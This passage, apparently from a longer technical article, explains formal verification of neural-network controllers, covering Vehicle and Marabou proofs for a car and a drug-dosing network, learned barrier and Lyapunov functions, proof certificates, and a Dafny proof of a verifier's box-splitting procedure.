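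If developers retrain the network, they only need to run the solver again, and the induction stays the same, which is an advantage the seL4 team did not have. In Agda and Rocq, Vehicle can also record a fingerprint of the network file, so that the proof fails if someone replaces the network without verifying the new one.

The disadvantage is that people have to trust both Marabou and Vehicle. The parts of Vehicle that handle training and solvers have about 64,000 lines of code. If either tool produces a wrong result, the Rocq theorem still holds for every controller that satisfies the inequality, but the network in the car may not satisfy it.

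#### A network that chooses drug doses

The 2026 paper's larger example is a simulated device that gives a patient repeated doses of the antibiotic vancomycin. Its network takes five inputs, including the current concentration of the drug in the blood, and has one output, the next dose. It has two hidden layers, of 128 and 64 units. The concentration must never exceed a limit, set to 30 in the example.

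After each dose, the concentration it contributes rises to a peak and then decays. The proof assumes that doses are far enough apart for the previous one to have passed its peak. From then on, earlier doses contribute less and less, so it is enough that the concentration C just before a new dose D, plus the new dose's peak, stays within the limit. With the parameters in the published example, this condition is approximately

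$$C + 0.0415\,D \le 30.$$

At a concentration of 20, for instance, the network may give a dose of at most about 240. The peak depends on exponential functions, which Marabou can't handle, but their values are constant for a given patient, so Vehicle uses rounded fractions in their place. The Rocq proof shows that the exact values lie within the rounded bounds. The Rocq part is about 1,200 lines long and covers any number of doses.

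The properties that Vehicle exported to Rocq are slightly weaker than this condition, because Marabou has difficulty with strict inequalities. Above a concentration of 29.7, they only require the dose to be less than 0.001. Such a dose could raise the concentration above the limit by about 0.00004, which is medically irrelevant, but it means the exported properties do not strictly imply the condition the theorem assumes. The specification also does not require the treatment to work, so a network that always gave almost no drug would satisfy it.

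### Barrier and Lyapunov functions

A person found the invariants for the car and the drug. For systems with more complicated physics, researchers often train a second network to find the invariant.

A *barrier function* B assigns a number to every state of the system. B must be at most 0 in every starting state and greater than 0 in every unsafe state. If B is at most 0 in one state, it must also be at most 0 in the next. The states where B is at most 0 then form an inductive invariant that contains no unsafe state. For the car, B could be the largest of |p + v + w| − 2, |p| − 3 and |x − p| − 0.25, where x is the latest reading.

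A *Lyapunov function* V proves that a system settles at a target state. V is 0 at the target and positive everywhere else, and it decreases as the system runs, much like the decreasing quantity in a proof that a loop stops. For example, suppose a heating controller at least halves the difference z between the actual and the desired temperature at every step. Then V = z² falls to at most a quarter of its previous value each time. In many systems, V decreases only near the target. If V decreases from every state where V ≤ c, other than the target, a system that starts in one of these states stays among them and, under mild conditions, approaches the target.

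Learning these functions is another case of guess-and-check. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) credits Chang and colleagues with popularising the approach. They trained a controller and a Lyapunov function together, while a solver searched for states that violated the conditions. As *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) explains, training uses only sampled states. The solver's final check matters because the conditions must also hold for all states in between.

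The systems are usually small. In *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026), a neural controller holds an iron ball at a set height, and the system has three state variables. The solver dReal confirmed the Lyapunov conditions for every state in a given region. For states very close to the target, the proof uses a standard test on a linear approximation of the system.

Checking these conditions is harder than checking a controller alone, because they combine the controller, the learned function and the equations of motion. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) notes that most methods for barrier functions depend on general-purpose solvers that scale poorly to deep networks. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, replaced such a solver with an extended version of α,β-CROWN.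 Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, used network designs that make the learned function V positive away from the target whatever the weights are, so the solver has fewer conditions to check. They tested this on an inverted pendulum and a path-tracking system.

Daggitt and colleagues object that the central part of such a safety argument is an unverified network that nobody can interpret. But an invariant can be valid without being understandable, and in the work on the iron ball and the pendulum, a solver did check the conditions.

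A more serious limitation is that the proof is about a mathematical model of the physical system. Most methods for learning barrier functions and controllers together assume that the model is fully known. The proof about the car leaves no margin for error in the model. If the wind speed can change by 1.1 instead of 1, the invariant allows a next position 3.1 metres from the middle of the road, but the edge is only 3 metres from the middle.

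### When nobody can write the specification

The car, the drug, the iron ball and the aircraft in ACAS Xu each have a few measurable quantities, and engineers can state what must be true of those quantities. But nobody has a formula for whether an image shows a pedestrian.

A person could prove in Rocq that a car brakes in time for pedestrians if its network detects every pedestrian within 30 metres. To prove that the network does this, the solver would need a mathematical description of all images that show a pedestrian within 30 metres. We use a network largely because we can't write this description as a short program.

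Local robustness is used in place of the missing specification because it can be stated without such a description. Alberti and colleagues see this as why the field focuses on it. But robustness can't replace the missing lemma in the proof about braking, because a network that outputs "no pedestrian" for every image is perfectly robust, and the car would never brake.

The cross-wind example avoids the problem by assuming that the sensor is accurate to within 0.25 metres. If a second network calculated the position from camera images, this assumption would be a claim about every image the camera might take, and nobody could state it precisely enough for a solver. Daggitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not easily apply to vision and language. They see it as complementary to work that gives statistical guarantees for networks used as sensors. Such a guarantee could support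 the sensor assumption, but the conclusion that the car stays on the road would then be statistical too.

### Certificates for a solver's answers

Even with a good specification, the safety proof depends on the solver, and network verifiers are complicated programs that have had bugs. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes verifying a whole verifier as close to infeasible. It is easier to make the verifier output a *proof certificate*, which a much simpler program can check.

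For a violation, the certificate is just an input. A certificate of safety records every case the verifier considered and a reason why each one is impossible. The network for the larger of two numbers can serve as an example:

$$z = x_1 - x_2, \qquad h = \max(0, z), \qquad y = x_2 + h,$$

with both inputs between 0 and 1. The verifier has to prove that y can't be 1.2 or more, and it splits on the ReLU unit.

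- If the unit is on, h = z. Adding this equation to the ones for z and y gives y − x₁ = 0. But y is at least 1.2 and x₁ is at most 1, so y − x₁ is at least 0.2.
- If the unit is off, h = 0, and the equation for y gives y − x₂ = 0. But y − x₂ is also at least 0.2.

For each case, the certificate only has to list how many times to add each equation. *Farkas's lemma*, a theorem about linear inequalities, guarantees that such a list exists whenever a set of linear equations and bounds has no solution. Marabou's linear-programming method can produce the list as it runs. The checker multiplies, adds and compares, and it needs no information about how the verifier found the numbers or chose its splits.

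Each case has a short list, but n undecided units can produce up to 2<sup>n</sup> cases. A certificate therefore reduces what people have to trust but does not make a hard property easy to prove.

Marabou's original checker was written in C++ and used floating-point numbers, so rounding errors could affect its result. Desmartin and colleagues wrote a new checker with exact arithmetic in Imandra, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant. They proved in Imandra that if the checker accepts the list for a case, the equations and bounds in that case have no solution. They also proved several facts about how the checker handles splits, but left a proof of the whole program for later. The new checker is more reliable but slower than the original. Exact arithmetic removes rounding errors from the checker, but not from the network when it runs.

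Such certificates could eventually replace the axiom in a Vehicle proof. Daggitt and colleagues suggest importing them into the proof assistant, so that the proof would no longer depend on the solver being correct. The person writing the proof would still not reason about why the network works. Imandra's theorem holds for any weights, which enter the calculation only as numbers to multiply.

#### A verifier's splitting procedure

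In *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine*, Davis, Sha and colleagues (2026) directly verified part of VERAPAK, a network verifier written in Python. When VERAPAK can't decide whether a whole box of inputs is safe, it divides the box into smaller ones. If this step lost part of the box, VERAPAK could miss a violation there.

Davis and colleagues used Dafny to model a procedure that divides a box into smaller ones. They proved that the smaller boxes lie inside the original, overlap only at their edges, and have the same total volume as the original. For instance, dividing each side of a 10 by 8 rectangle into four gives 16 pieces that fill it.

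They also proved that the splitting ends. With exact real numbers, VERAPAK could divide a box forever, but a computer can't split an interval between two neighbouring floating-point numbers. The proof uses 2<sup>−149</sup>, the smallest positive number in the 32-bit format, as the minimum width. An interval of width 1 reaches it after 149 halvings. For a network with five inputs, this allows 745 halvings in a row, which could produce 2<sup>745</sup> boxes, or about 10<sup>224</sup>. The proof therefore rules out an infinite loop, but VERAPAK may still not finish in a useful time.

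The Dafny proof is about a model of the Python code, not the code itself. The model uses exact real numbers for the edges of the boxes and assumes that a NumPy sorting function works correctly. The Python code can behave differently. For example, when VERAPAK's published method cuts the interval from 0 to 1 into ten pieces in ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, the sixth piece ends at 0.6 and the seventh begins at 0.6000000000000001. This particular gap is harmless because no 64-bit number lies inside it, but the Dafny model has no gap. Davis and colleagues therefore test the Python code on generated inputs to check whether it satisfies the conditions they proved for the model.

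The Dafny model also leaves out the network. Where VERAPAK would call another tool to analyse a box, the model allows any of the answers "safe", "unsafe" and "unknown". The proof that the splitting ends therefore holds for every network, including one for which the answer is always "unknown".
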